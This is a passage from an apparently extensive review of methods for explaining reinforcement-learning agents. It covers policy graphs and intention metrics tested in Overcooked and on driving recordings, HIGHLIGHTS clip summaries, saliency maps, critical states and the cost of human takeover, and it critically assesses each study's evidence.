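new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

If the agent's action would raise a pump from 2 volts to 4, smoothing with α = 0.3 would raise it to 2.6 instead. The system then simulates the tanks under the smoothed control and compares the results.

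It also adds places where an explanation can go wrong. The coordinator may pick the wrong tool. On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5 per cent of the time with examples in its prompt, while the smallest model tested did so 85 per cent of the time without examples. The value of α may also be wrong. If "conservative" is taken to mean 0.3 but the operator meant something milder, the answer will be accurate for 0.3 but won't address what the operator wanted to know.

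Questions about a whole new control strategy, such as simply switching each pump on or off, are even riskier because the system has to write a program for the strategy. Kim and colleagues found that the program sometimes did not match the request. Checking and debugging greatly reduced failures, but the checker is also a language model, so it can also make mistakes.

The last step is the hardest to check. The explainer relates the charts to background information about the plant, and may add a plausible physical reason that no tool has tested. Kim and colleagues judged these explanations themselves, from a handful of examples, and did not test them with operators. Stronger language models should choose tools and write code more reliably, but they cannot make a misleading SHAP chart faithful, and fluent text may stop operators from questioning a chart they would have doubted on its own. A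 sensible interface would show the operator which tool ran, and its settings, next to the explanation.

### Matching the method to the question

The methods answer different questions and need different things from whoever applies them:

| Question | Method | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input affected the choice? | Saliency map | A way to run the policy on altered inputs and read its scores | What the agent has learned about those parts |
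| Which expected rewards favoured this action over that one? | Reward decomposition | Separate reward terms and accurate Q-values for each | What in the scene produced the expectation |
| What was the action meant to lead to, and why not another? | Action-influence graph | A hand-drawn causal graph and training data | Whether the network's choice depended on that purpose |
| Which quantities influence one another as the agent plays? | CausalXRL | A complete list of variables and recorded play | Individual moves, if the variables are too coarse |
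| What change to the scene would have changed the action? | Counterfactual search | A simulator or another way to edit the scene realistically | Why the change makes a difference |

Combining methods can close some of the gaps. For instance, Anderson and colleagues computed a separate saliency map for each reward component, so viewers could see which objects the agent relied on to predict damage to friends. But their participants found that this gave them much more to look at.

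Some questions are about a habit rather than a single action. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, describe warehouse robots that repeatedly drive at each other and swerve at the last moment. An explanation of one swerve may pick out details of that encounter, such as a nearby shelf, that have nothing to do with the habit. They also imagine a music service that answers a tenth of all requests with "The Final Countdown". The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so explaining one choice would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to count how often the song plays to notice it.

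## Describing an agent from its observed behaviour

Policy graphs show how often an agent takes each action in each situation, and which situation follows. Building one requires only recordings of the agent's behaviour, so the method suits outside auditors.

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, proposed the method for robots that work with people. They observe that even co-workers who can read a robot's control code may learn little from it about the behaviour that affects them. Their system can describe robots controlled by hand-written conditions, tables of learned values or neural networks. In an example cited by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, a robot reports that it moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part.

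### From recordings to a graph

Building a policy graph takes four steps:

1. Record the agent at work, noting the state, the action and the next state at every step.
2. Translate each state into predicates, which are simple statements about it such as "holding a dish" or "the soup is ready".
3. Treat all moments with the same predicates as one node of the graph, and count which actions and which nodes followed.
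4. Divide these counts by the number of visits to the node.

If N counts occurrences in the recordings, the result is

P(s′, a | s) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s)

The probability that an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′ is the product of P(a | s), which describes the agent's policy, and P(s′ | a, s), which describes how the environment responds. In a shared environment, the second probability also depends on what other people and agents do.

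One graph of an *Overcooked* agent has a node in which the agent holds a dish, the soup is ready, and an onion dispenser is directly in front. In the recordings, the agent moves right from there, towards the soup, 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent of the time, it tries to interact with the dispenser, which has no effect because its hands are full. These wasted moves are easy to see in the graph, but a player watching a single game might not notice them.

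*pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for building such graphs and answering three questions about them.

- **What will you do when you are in state X?** The program finds every node that fits the description, such as all those in which the soup is ready, and combines their action probabilities.
- **When do you perform action A?** The program lists the nodes in which A is the agent's most likely action. For "interact", the list might include a node in which the agent is empty-handed, the soup is cooking and a pile of dishes is in front. A person can work out that the agent is fetching a dish for the soup. The full list may be very long, though, and the program does not pick out which predicates matter.
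- **Why did you not perform action A in state X?** The program looks for similar nodes in which the agent usually does perform A, and reports which predicates differ.

The last answer needs the most interpretation. Suppose an agent is holding a dish, and someone asks why it didn't move up. The program might return a similar node in which the agent does move up and the nearest soup is above it instead of to its left. The questioner may conclude that the agent was heading for the soup, but the program has only compared two sets of predicates, which doesn't show that moving the soup would change the action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that policy graphs cannot answer true counterfactual questions, because observed frequencies don't show what would happen under a change nobody made. If the agent rarely or never took the alternative action in that state, there may also be nothing to compare.

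Missing data can produce misleading answers to the other questions too. In the version built for *Overcooked*, if no node fits a description, the program uses the nodes that differ from it in the fewest predicates. If no node is close enough, it gives every action the same probability. Someone who didn't know this rule could conclude that the agent behaves randomly.

### Putting the graph in control

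Answers that sound sensible may still describe the agent badly. Hayes and Shah checked their system's sentences against explanations that people had written. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao looked for a test that didn't depend on human judgement in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (2021). They turned the graph into a surrogate agent, which looks up the current node at every step and takes the action the original agent took most often there. If the graph captures the agent's behaviour, the surrogate should behave like the agent.

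Climent and colleagues tried this on Cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright for 200 steps. They began with ten predicates based on Hayes and Shah's work, such as "pole falling left" and "cart near the middle". The surrogate kept dropping the pole or running off the track. They suspected that the trained agent had learned to recognise a pole that leans to one side but stays stable because the cart is moving. No predicate described this situation, and reading the explanations had not been enough to reveal the gap. After they added two predicates for it, one for each side, the surrogate began to work.

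They then trained 105 agents for different lengths of time, built a graph for each, and compared five ways of choosing the actions:

| Source of each action | Runs that reached 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Trained agent | 78.65% |
| Surrogate | 78.16% |
| Trained agent or surrogate, picked at random | 72.95% |
| Trained agent or a random move, picked at random | 5.54% |
| Random moves | 0% |

The trained agent and the surrogate succeeded almost equally often. Replacing about half of the agent's actions with random ones ruined its performance, while replacing them with the surrogate's did little harm, so the surrogate's actions must at least have been compatible with the agent's.

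But similar success is weak evidence that the surrogate balanced the pole in the same way. One cart could keep the pole up with small corrections on the spot, and another by sweeping along the track. Climent and colleagues compared how far the cart moved on average in each run and found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between agent and surrogate, against 0.55 for the movement of the pole. They conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the agent's general strategy but may not explain individual runs accurately.

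For agents trained for between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, the surrogates succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs, while the original agents succeeded in fewer. Climent and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph generalises well. But better performance is less desirable in an explanation, because a surrogate that outperforms the agent has failed to copy some of the agent's mistakes, which may be what an overseer most needs to know about.

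Even the correlation of 0.26 compares averages over whole runs. A stricter test would be to give the agent and the surrogate the same states and count how often their actions match, as Zhang and colleagues did to check their causal models.

### Policy graphs in Overcooked

Cartpole has no other players. Researchers from the same Barcelona group moved on to Overcooked-AI, where an agent's behaviour may depend on its partner, and published the results in 2024. They trained an agent for each of five kitchens and described every state with ten predicates:

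| What the predicates describe | Number of predicates | Values each can take |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is holding | 1 | 5 |
| What its partner is holding | 1 | 5 |
| The state of the pot | 1 | 4 |
| The next move towards the nearest onion, tomato, dish, pot, serving counter or soup | 6 | 6 |
| The partner's direction from the agent | 1 | 8 |

Multiplying the possibilities gives 5 × 5 × 4 × 6⁶ × 8 = 37,324,800 states. The researchers built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps, or at most 600,000 moments. Even if every moment had been a different state, the recordings would have covered only about 1.6 per cent of the states. The real gap is smaller because many combinations cannot occur, but the surrogates still met states missing from their graphs. A surrogate then used a node that differed by one predicate, if there was one, and otherwise moved at random.

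The group compared greedy graphs, which keep only the most common action in each state, with stochastic graphs, which keep all the actions and their probabilities. At the *Overcooked* node with the onion dispenser, a greedy surrogate would always move right, while a stochastic one would reach for an onion a fifth of the time.

The researchers tested the surrogates on 500 fixed random seeds, which set the chance events in each game. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, the greedy surrogates consistently scored higher than the original agents, apparently because they had dropped the originals' less useful moves. In Coordination Ring, where players must avoid blocking each other, the greedy surrogates failed and the stochastic ones scored almost as well as the originals. Making the same choice every time may be harmful there because two players who block each other need some variation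 to get free, although the experiment did not test this. The researchers recommend stochastic graphs for explanations because they followed the original behaviour more consistently.

To test whether an explanation has to mention the partner, the researchers built each graph with neither partner predicate, with each one alone, and with both. In most kitchens, the surrogates performed adequately without these predicates. But adding the partner's direction raised the typical score or made it steadier in several cases, and in Forced Coordination, where neither player can serve a soup alone, the surrogates performed well only when it was included.

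Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues later reported a particularly clear case in Forced Coordination, where an agent trained to play with a model of human behaviour earned about 108 points per game with that partner. When the graph left out the partner's direction, the agent's surrogate scored about zero, whether or not the graph included what the partner was holding. When the graph included the direction, the surrogate came within nine points of the original, and within one point if the graph left out what the partner was holding. By contrast, a self-play agent in the same kitchen scored 395, and its surrogates came within 20 points of that with any of the four sets. Whether an explanation should include the partner therefore depends on the agent as well as the kitchen.

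Predicates that improve the surrogate also make the graph larger. The two partner predicates multiply the number of possible states by 40, so there are fewer recordings of each state and more nodes for a reader to look through.

### Desires and intentions

The answers so far describe what an agent does in a given situation, but not what it is trying to achieve. To address this, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let an observer add supposed desires to the graph and test them against the recordings.

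A desire d consists of a set of states, S_d, and an action, a_d, that would fulfil the desire in those states. For the desire to serve soup, S_d contains every state in which the agent is holding soup and facing the serving counter, and a_d is "interact". The graph directly shows how often the agent is in such a state and how often it then takes the action. In Asymmetric Advantages, one self-play agent never served soup, although it often put onions in the pots. This is enough to reject the guess that it wants to serve soup, at least when playing with the recorded partner.

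An agent is rarely one action away from fulfilling a desire, so the method also works backwards to earlier states. The intention I_d(s) is the probability that an agent starting in s will reach S_d and take the action. To calculate it, one adds up all the paths p that lead there:

I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

Suppose an agent in state A reaches the serving counter with probability 0.8 and, once there, serves with probability 0.9. If it fails at either point, it never serves. In state A, its intention to serve is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

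If an agent that misses the counter always returns to A instead, it gets another chance. The intention then satisfies I = 0.72 + 0.2 × I, so I = 0.9. Paths can loop like this indefinitely, so the program starts from S_d, passes the probabilities back through the graph, and stops following a path when its contribution becomes negligible.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the user set a commitment threshold, C, which determines how high the intention value must be before an observer says that the agent intends to serve. A value of 0.72 counts at C = 0.7 but not at C = 0.8. A lower threshold lets the observer attribute an intention to the agent more of the time, but more of those intentions will go unfulfilled.

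The program can then answer questions about the agent's purpose. In one Cramped Room state, the agent stands at a finished pot with a dish in its hands. When asked what the agent intends to do, the program returns "serve soup", with an intention of 0.82. When asked how, it gives the most promising path: interact to take the soup, move right, move down and interact again to serve. To explain a single action, it reports how likely the action is to increase the intention and by how much.

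This calculation measures only how likely an agent is to reach a goal, which is less than "intention" usually means. A robot in a corridor with one exit would have a high intention of reaching the exit however it chose its moves. The definition also sets no time limit, so serving in three steps counts the same as serving in three hundred. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise models an intention as the probability of reaching a goal with no limit on time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they tested an agent that moved at random. Once the program attributed an intention to the agent, the agent was likely to fulfil it. The random agent could still be recognised because it spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in Cramped Room in states where the program attributed an intention to it.

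They therefore report two metrics together:

- **Attributed intention probability** is the share of time during which at least one intention reaches the threshold. They use it to measure interpretability.
- **Expected intention** is the average value of the intention during that time. They use it to measure reliability.

The second metric averages only values that have already passed the threshold, so with C = 0.5 it can't be lower than 50 per cent, even for a poor explanation. It is also a forecast, calculated from the graph's own probabilities. Someone would have to check it against new recordings to find out how often the agent fulfils the intentions.

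In Forced Coordination with C = 0.5, the program attributed an intention to one self-play agent 77 per cent of the time, with an expected intention of 91 per cent. Its partner could reach neither the pot nor the serving counter, so none of the proposed desires applied to it. An observer would have to suggest others, such as putting an onion on the shared counter. In Cramped Room, the program attributed an intention to the agents that specialised in serving only about 15 per cent of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

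The metrics also revealed an agent that had learned almost nothing, which the team's reward alone would not have shown. In Asymmetric Advantages, an agent trained to work with a model of human play was part of a pair that scored 102 points on average, but it never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the proposed desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that it was behaving randomly while its partner did all the work.

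Plotting an agent's attributed intentions over a single game can show where an explanation fails. In one game in Forced Coordination, an agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps while both pots were full of soup and it waited for its partner to pass a dish across the counter. Later it held soup next to the serving counter but did not serve it. It kept turning and trying to interact with an onion on the counter, in a state that was missing from the graph. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear and had never before held soup while an onion was there. They could test this by placing an onion on the counter in other games and checking whether the agent got stuck again.

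### Explaining a car from recordings

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. It uses 830 trajectories of about 20 seconds each, roughly four and a half hours of driving. Eleven predicates describe the car's speed, steering, position in its lane and next turn, and whether pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights or other relevant features are ahead. The researchers labelled actions, such as braking or turning left, by applying thresholds to the recorded speed, acceleration and steering.

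They then wrote a list of desires. Nine are safe, such as keeping to the lane or braking for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Four are unsafe, such as failing to brake for a stop sign. With C = 0.5, the results included the following:

| Desire | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
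| Let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Montese and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the car's behaviour is interpretable. The top row is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from keeping to the lane. The car fulfils that desire if it is moving forward in its lane and then goes straight, accelerates or brakes, so almost any action except a turn counts. The rarer desires matter more for safety but have much less data. The crosswalk figure represents about 330 half-second frames, many presumably from the same few encounters.

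The stop-sign results also depend heavily on how the researchers defined the desires. In the daytime recordings, the car had an attributed intention to ignore a stop sign 3.6 per cent of the time and to heed one 2.6 per cent of the time. These figures don't mean that it drove through most stop signs, because one braking action near a sign fulfils the desire to heed it, and any other action by a moving car fulfils the desire to ignore it. A car that coasts for half a second and then stops correctly would fulfil both.

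At night, both figures were zero. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's vision may have been at fault, the labels may have been wrong, or the night recordings may come from areas without stop signs. By definition, every action near a stop sign fulfils one desire or the other, so two zeros mean that the night-time graph contains practically no states in which the car is moving near a sign. The likely cause is a gap in the recordings or the map rather than a change in how the car drove.

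Traffic lights were harder to analyse because the predicates record whether a light faces the car but not its colour, which the nuScenes map doesn't include. The researchers assumed that every light was red, which gave an expected intention to brake or stop of 83.6 per cent. They attribute most of the remaining 16.4 per cent to green lights and some to possible traffic violations, but the graph cannot separate the two. It would also count a car that braked behind a queue at a green light as obeying a red one. The figure therefore cannot show whether the car runs red lights.

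One scene shows how leaving out an important desire can produce a poor explanation. The car was changing lanes and braked when another vehicle cut in front of it without signalling. The program attributed to the car an intention to change lanes to the right, with a value of 0.589, for which the best plan was to accelerate and turn right. Its explanation for braking was a 20 per cent chance of furthering a lane change to the left, by only 0.008. An observer would have said that the car braked to avoid a collision, but the program couldn't give that explanation because, as Montese and colleagues acknowledge, collision avoidance was not on the list of desires.

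In the same scene, the intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre itself. The researchers traced the delay to a stretch of lane divider missing from the map, an error they found only because they compared the graph with the scene. They have not yet tested the explanations on drivers or passengers.

### Choosing the predicates

A policy graph can't distinguish situations that its predicates describe identically, and it may not be obvious that a distinction is missing. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent that is rewarded for moving up at a green light and penalised for moving up at a red one. The agent always moves up at green, which is rare, and left at yellow. At red, it chooses at random between left, right and down. One graph separates green from the other colours, and another separates red but merges green with yellow.

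The first graph captures the decision that earns the reward, but the second scores better on a common measure of quality, the average uncertainty about the agent's next action. Isolating red removes more uncertainty because red is common, even though the agent's choice among the three safe moves makes no difference. A developer who picked predicates by this measure alone would miss the most important fact about the agent.

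Action probabilities are also hard to estimate in rarely visited states. If the recordings contain five visits to a state and the car braked every time, the graph gives braking a probability of 1. But a car that brakes there only 60 per cent of the time would also brake on all five visits in about 8 per cent of cases. Borrowing data from a similar state may not help. Two scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian is ahead are one predicate apart, so the rule used in *Overcooked* would treat them as close neighbours. An interface could at least show the number of visits next to each probability.

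The calculation of intentions also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current node. For example, a warehouse robot might always turn into the loading bay when it reaches a junction from the north and never when it comes from the south. If it arrives equally often from each side and the predicates leave out its direction, the graph will give it an intention of 0.5 at the junction in both cases, when the correct value is 1 from the north and 0 from the south.

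Programs can generate the categories instead. Saulières describes CAPS, which builds a graph of abstract states and highlights the most important ones. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that automatically generated predicates may rest on arbitrary thresholds that mean little to a person, such as the exact sugar level that counts as "high".

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from the internal signals that a robot's policy network computes from its observations, without hand-written predicates. The method averages these signals over short stretches of time, and a clustering algorithm groups similar stretches. Each group becomes a node, and a model that handles both images and text captions it from sample pictures. As in a policy graph, the connections between nodes show how often one behaviour followed another. The nodes also show what share of the runs passing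 through them succeeded.

This saves an expert from writing predicates, but it requires access to the policy network, which an outside auditor may not have. The captions are also guesses, in this case generated by a model. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their transition probabilities ignore how the robot reached a node. As an alternative, they offer a tree that keeps each sequence of behaviours separate but needs many more nodes.

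In a test of the graphs, 18 people examined 60 recorded runs of a robot arm on each of three tasks and decided which extra training demonstrations would improve it most. They used the graph for one of the first two tasks and a video browser for the other. They rated the effort about 38 per cent lower and the time pressure about 40 per cent lower with the graph than with the browser. For the third task they could choose either tool, and 16 of the 18 picked the graph.

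Their decisions were not measurably better, though. Bauer and colleagues had already retrained the robot on each option, so they could measure how far each choice fell short of the best one. With the graph, the shortfall was about 8 percentage points of success, not significantly different from the shortfall with the videos. With so few participants, the graph could have been several points better or worse than the videos. In the cooking task, none of the options made a significant difference, so participants could hardly choose badly. The graph also didn't fully replace the videos, since people could click on a node or connection to watch the recordings behind it.

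## Choosing which moments a person should see

Recordings show directly how an agent behaves, but nobody has time to watch them all. A self-driving car may spend an hour in a traffic jam, and a person who watches that hour learns almost nothing about what the car would do if someone stepped into the road. They may also have stopped watching closely by the time something important happens. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore look for a way to pick a few short clips that show a viewer as much as possible about what an agent can and cannot do. The clips should include the agent's failures as well as its best moments.

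### How HIGHLIGHTS picks clips

HIGHLIGHTS, their algorithm, favours states in which the choice of action matters most. It scores the importance of a state as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose a warehouse robot has three possible actions. On an empty stretch of floor, their Q-values are 10, 9.5 and 9, so the importance is 1. Beside a worker, they are 10, 2 and −20, so the importance is 30. A robot that always takes the best action has an expected return of 10 in both places. But a mistake beside the worker lowers the return far more, so HIGHLIGHTS would rank that moment higher.

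The algorithm scores the importance of each state as the agent plays a series of simulated games. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one in the summary if its own score is higher. Each clip also includes the states around the chosen one, since a single frame would mean little. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, drawn from 50 games.

The highest-scoring moments may all look alike, such as five near misses at the same corner. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces the old state only if the new one is more important. This allows a less important but unusual moment to stay in the summary.

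To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. People watched summaries of two agents at a time, chose which should play on their behalf, and earned a bonus for picking the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips especially misled people comparing the strongest agent with the weakest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the diversity rule helped significantly only with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

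People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. When people in the first experiment compared the two stronger agents, they picked the better one more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't tell what a short summary has left out.

### Adding saliency maps

A clip shows what the agent did, but not which parts of the screen influenced it. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether saliency maps could provide this information. They trained three neural networks to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with different rewards. One earned the ordinary score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one earned the ordinary score but lost points whenever a ghost caught it.

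Huber and colleagues first had to change the importance formula. This version of the game had nine actions, some almost interchangeable, and two of the agents clearly neglected certain actions, so the lowest Q-value could be an arbitrary number for an action the agent had hardly tried. The new formula used the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values.

The researchers divided 133 people into four groups. Participants named up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and then picked the agent they thought played better in each of three pairs.

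| Clips | Saliency maps | Average score for naming objects | Correct choice of player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly improved the object scores with and without maps, and helped people choose between players when there were no maps (p = 0.014). The maps had no statistically significant effect on either task. There was weak evidence that they helped people choose between players after seeing random clips (p = 0.062) and describe strategies in their own words after seeing HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088).

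People mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. Some people in the pilot studies thought an agent was good because its attention ranged widely, but the agent had not learned what to attend to. The object scores may also understate how useful the maps were. Huber and colleagues based the correct answers on each agent's reward, because nobody knows for certain what a network relies on. They suspect that the agents did not attend directly to their goals, in which case someone who read a map correctly could have lost points.

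### Critical states and taking over

A passenger in a self-driving car may have only seconds to decide whether to take the wheel. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose preparing people for such decisions by showing them the agent's critical states, where it strongly prefers a few actions to all the others.

They offer two definitions. One uses only the policy, and counts a state as critical if the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is below a threshold. The other counts a state as critical if the best Q-value exceeds the average by more than a threshold t:

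max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

This gives three ways of scoring a state from its Q-values, and they can disagree:

| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10, 2, −20 | 30 | 8 | 12.7 |
| 10, 9.9, −20 | 30 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the robot might be able to pass a worker on either side but must not go straight ahead. The measure Huber and colleagues adopted would skip this moment, though an overseer would probably want to see it.

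How well the entropy definition works depends on how the agent was trained. Ordinary training can produce a policy that gives one action nearly all the probability in every state, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible, so that they strongly favored one action only where the choice mattered.

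A person who sees the agent choose a wrong action in a critical state can refuse to use it. If they do use it, they should take over in situations that they consider critical but the agent apparently does not. For example, a passenger who has seen a car treat pedestrians as critical only at crossings should be ready to brake for pedestrians elsewhere on the road.

Huang and colleagues first tested how 72 people responded to hand-picked critical states from *Pong*. A wrong action sharply reduced people's trust, but a missing critical state did not significantly reduce it. Almost half of those who saw the agent handle every critical state correctly still said they would take over in similar situations, even though they would not need to.

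The main experiment used two driving policies. The better one crashed about once every 700 steps. The weaker one crashed about once every 640 and also failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people each saw either ten critical states for each policy, randomly chosen states, or a minute of ordinary driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take over from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). This group was also less inclined than the others to take over from either policy.

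This is only partial evidence that people would take over at the right times. The analysis pooled all seven critical situations, including some that the weaker policy could handle, so it shows that people learned which policy needed more supervision, but not that they could tell when it needed help. Participants also rated situations on a questionnaire rather than controlling a moving car.

### The cost of taking over

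Taking over too often is also a problem, because an agent that needs constant correction is of little use. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) formalises this trade-off. At each step, a human operator may take over for h steps, with a penalty of c. The human's and the agent's policies are fixed, and the aim is to find the takeover rule that earns the team the most reward after these penalties.

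If the situation at the end of the h steps would be equally good either way, taking over pays when

expected reward with human − expected reward with agent > c

Suppose taking over from the agent carries a penalty of 2. If the operator would earn 9 over the next five steps and the agent 4, taking over gains 3. If the agent would earn 8, taking over loses 1. Someone who knew both policies could work out the best rule for when to take over, but the operator doesn't know the agent's policy. A summary of the agent's behaviour helps the operator estimate what it would do, and so how much taking over would gain.

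Menkes and colleagues propose three scores for choosing a summary. Each is computed by training a model on the summary alone, as a stand-in for the viewer, and testing it on episodes outside the summary. Two scores are based on how uncertain or inaccurate the model's estimates of the agent's Q-values are, and the third on how well the model predicts the agent's actions. There are too many possible summaries to try them all, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly recombines the best ones found so far.

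The researchers tested only the third score, with 160 people and a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane the researchers made it repeat a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. Each person watched a five-episode summary with a high or low score, then chose, from each pair of paused scenes, the one in which they would take over. People who had seen a high-scoring summary chose better (p = 0.02).

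Participants had to pick one scene from each pair, so the test could not measure how often they would take over needlessly. It also compared good summaries only with poor ones, not with HIGHLIGHTS or with no summary. The third score leaves out c, h and the human's ability. Correctly predicting the agent counts as much on an empty road as beside another car, although Menkes and colleagues point out that needless lane changes on an empty road hardly matter to someone deciding whether to take over.

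### Summarising several agents

When several robots work together, showing a separate summary of each can be misleading. Suppose two rescue robots follow one of three plans:

| Share of runs | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Carries a victim | Fights the fire |
| 30% | Fights the fire | Clears rubble |
| 30% | Fights the fire | Fetches supplies |

Fighting the fire is the most common task for each robot, so side-by-side summaries would suggest that they do it together. They never do.

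*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) combines the robots' records of a run into one Hasse diagram, a chart of which tasks must come before which. The diagram labels each task with the robots that did it. If robot 1 does task A and then C, while robot 2 does B and then helps with C, arrows run from A to C and from B to C. No arrow connects A and B because the records don't establish which came first.

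With nine robots and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes, compared with 534 in a set of separate graphs. This comparison overstates the diagrams' advantage, because each diagram covers one run and the graphs covered 100. Each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram, so someone still has to choose which to show.

The interface turned the diagrams into tables of tasks and rules about their order, and showed the three most frequent plans. In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with it, compared with 3.1 using separate graphs. They rated the two similarly, with a significant difference only for completeness.

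A second study, with 21 people, tested written answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. The answers distinguish tasks that must be done first from tasks that may need to be done first. People predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with answers merged from separate graphs for all three types of question. They also rated these answers higher. But the method can become unwieldy. In a simulated warehouse with 19 tasks, Boggess and colleagues found that it produced 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

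### Where selection fails

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong in the situations where the agent is dangerous. Suppose the true values beside the worker are 10, 2 and −20, but the robot estimates them at 10, 9.5 and 9 because it has never learned that people can step backwards. The importance falls from 30 to 1, so the summary leaves out the moment an overseer most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents. Viewers are unlikely to notice the gap. The *Pong* participants hardly reacted to a missing critical state, and a situation may be missing from a five-clip summary only because there was no room for it.

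Large gaps between Q-values can also pick out unhelpful behaviour. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) ranked whole runs of *Lunar Lander*, recorded throughout training, by their average gap. The top five all lasted until the 1,000-step limit and earned 117 points on average. When the researchers also weighted each state by how close it seemed to the goal, the top five averaged 207 points and 319 steps. The weighted ranking is better for finding successful runs, but an overseer who saw only those runs would miss the failures.

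Striking moments also give a poor picture of ordinary behaviour. Five near misses could come from one bad morning or a whole year, and clips of skilful escapes would not show that a robot blocks the aisle for most of the day. In a pilot study by Menkes and colleagues, people tried to recognise a driving agent from its summary. If the summary contained collisions, they tended to match it with scenes of collisions, regardless of the car's speed or how it changed lanes. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. A caption such as "3 times in 10,000 trips" would do this, and the number could come from a policy graph.

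Written summaries can cover more ordinary behaviour. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model summarise 50 recorded episodes of an agent in a simple grid world. Of 192 people, 75.5 per cent preferred its text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, but they were not significantly better at identifying the agent from the text than from the clips. For one of the three agents, readers of the text were still significantly more confident.

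*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) points out that the best clips for a viewer also depend on what that person already believes, which neither Q-value gaps nor entropy takes into account. Someone with a theory about a fault needs to see cases that could prove the theory wrong. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for clips by description, such as those in which a car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. The study used a simulated car built to drive normally until it was in a particular position beside another car, and then try to cause collisions. Thirteen graduate students watched two videos, proposed a trigger for the change in behavior, and then investigated further, eight with the search tool and five by watching clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

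On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with the search tool and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with the chosen clips. The groups were tiny and started from different levels, so the scores are weak evidence, but the participants' comments help explain them. The chosen clips clustered around crashes and often left out what triggered them, and viewers could not request cases to test their theories. Three of the five abandoned the correct answer for a vaguer one. A search tool is less useful to someone who doesn't yet suspect anything, and Amitai and colleagues imagine people starting with HIGHLIGHTS and then searching for more clips of whatever looks odd.

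## Policies built to be readable

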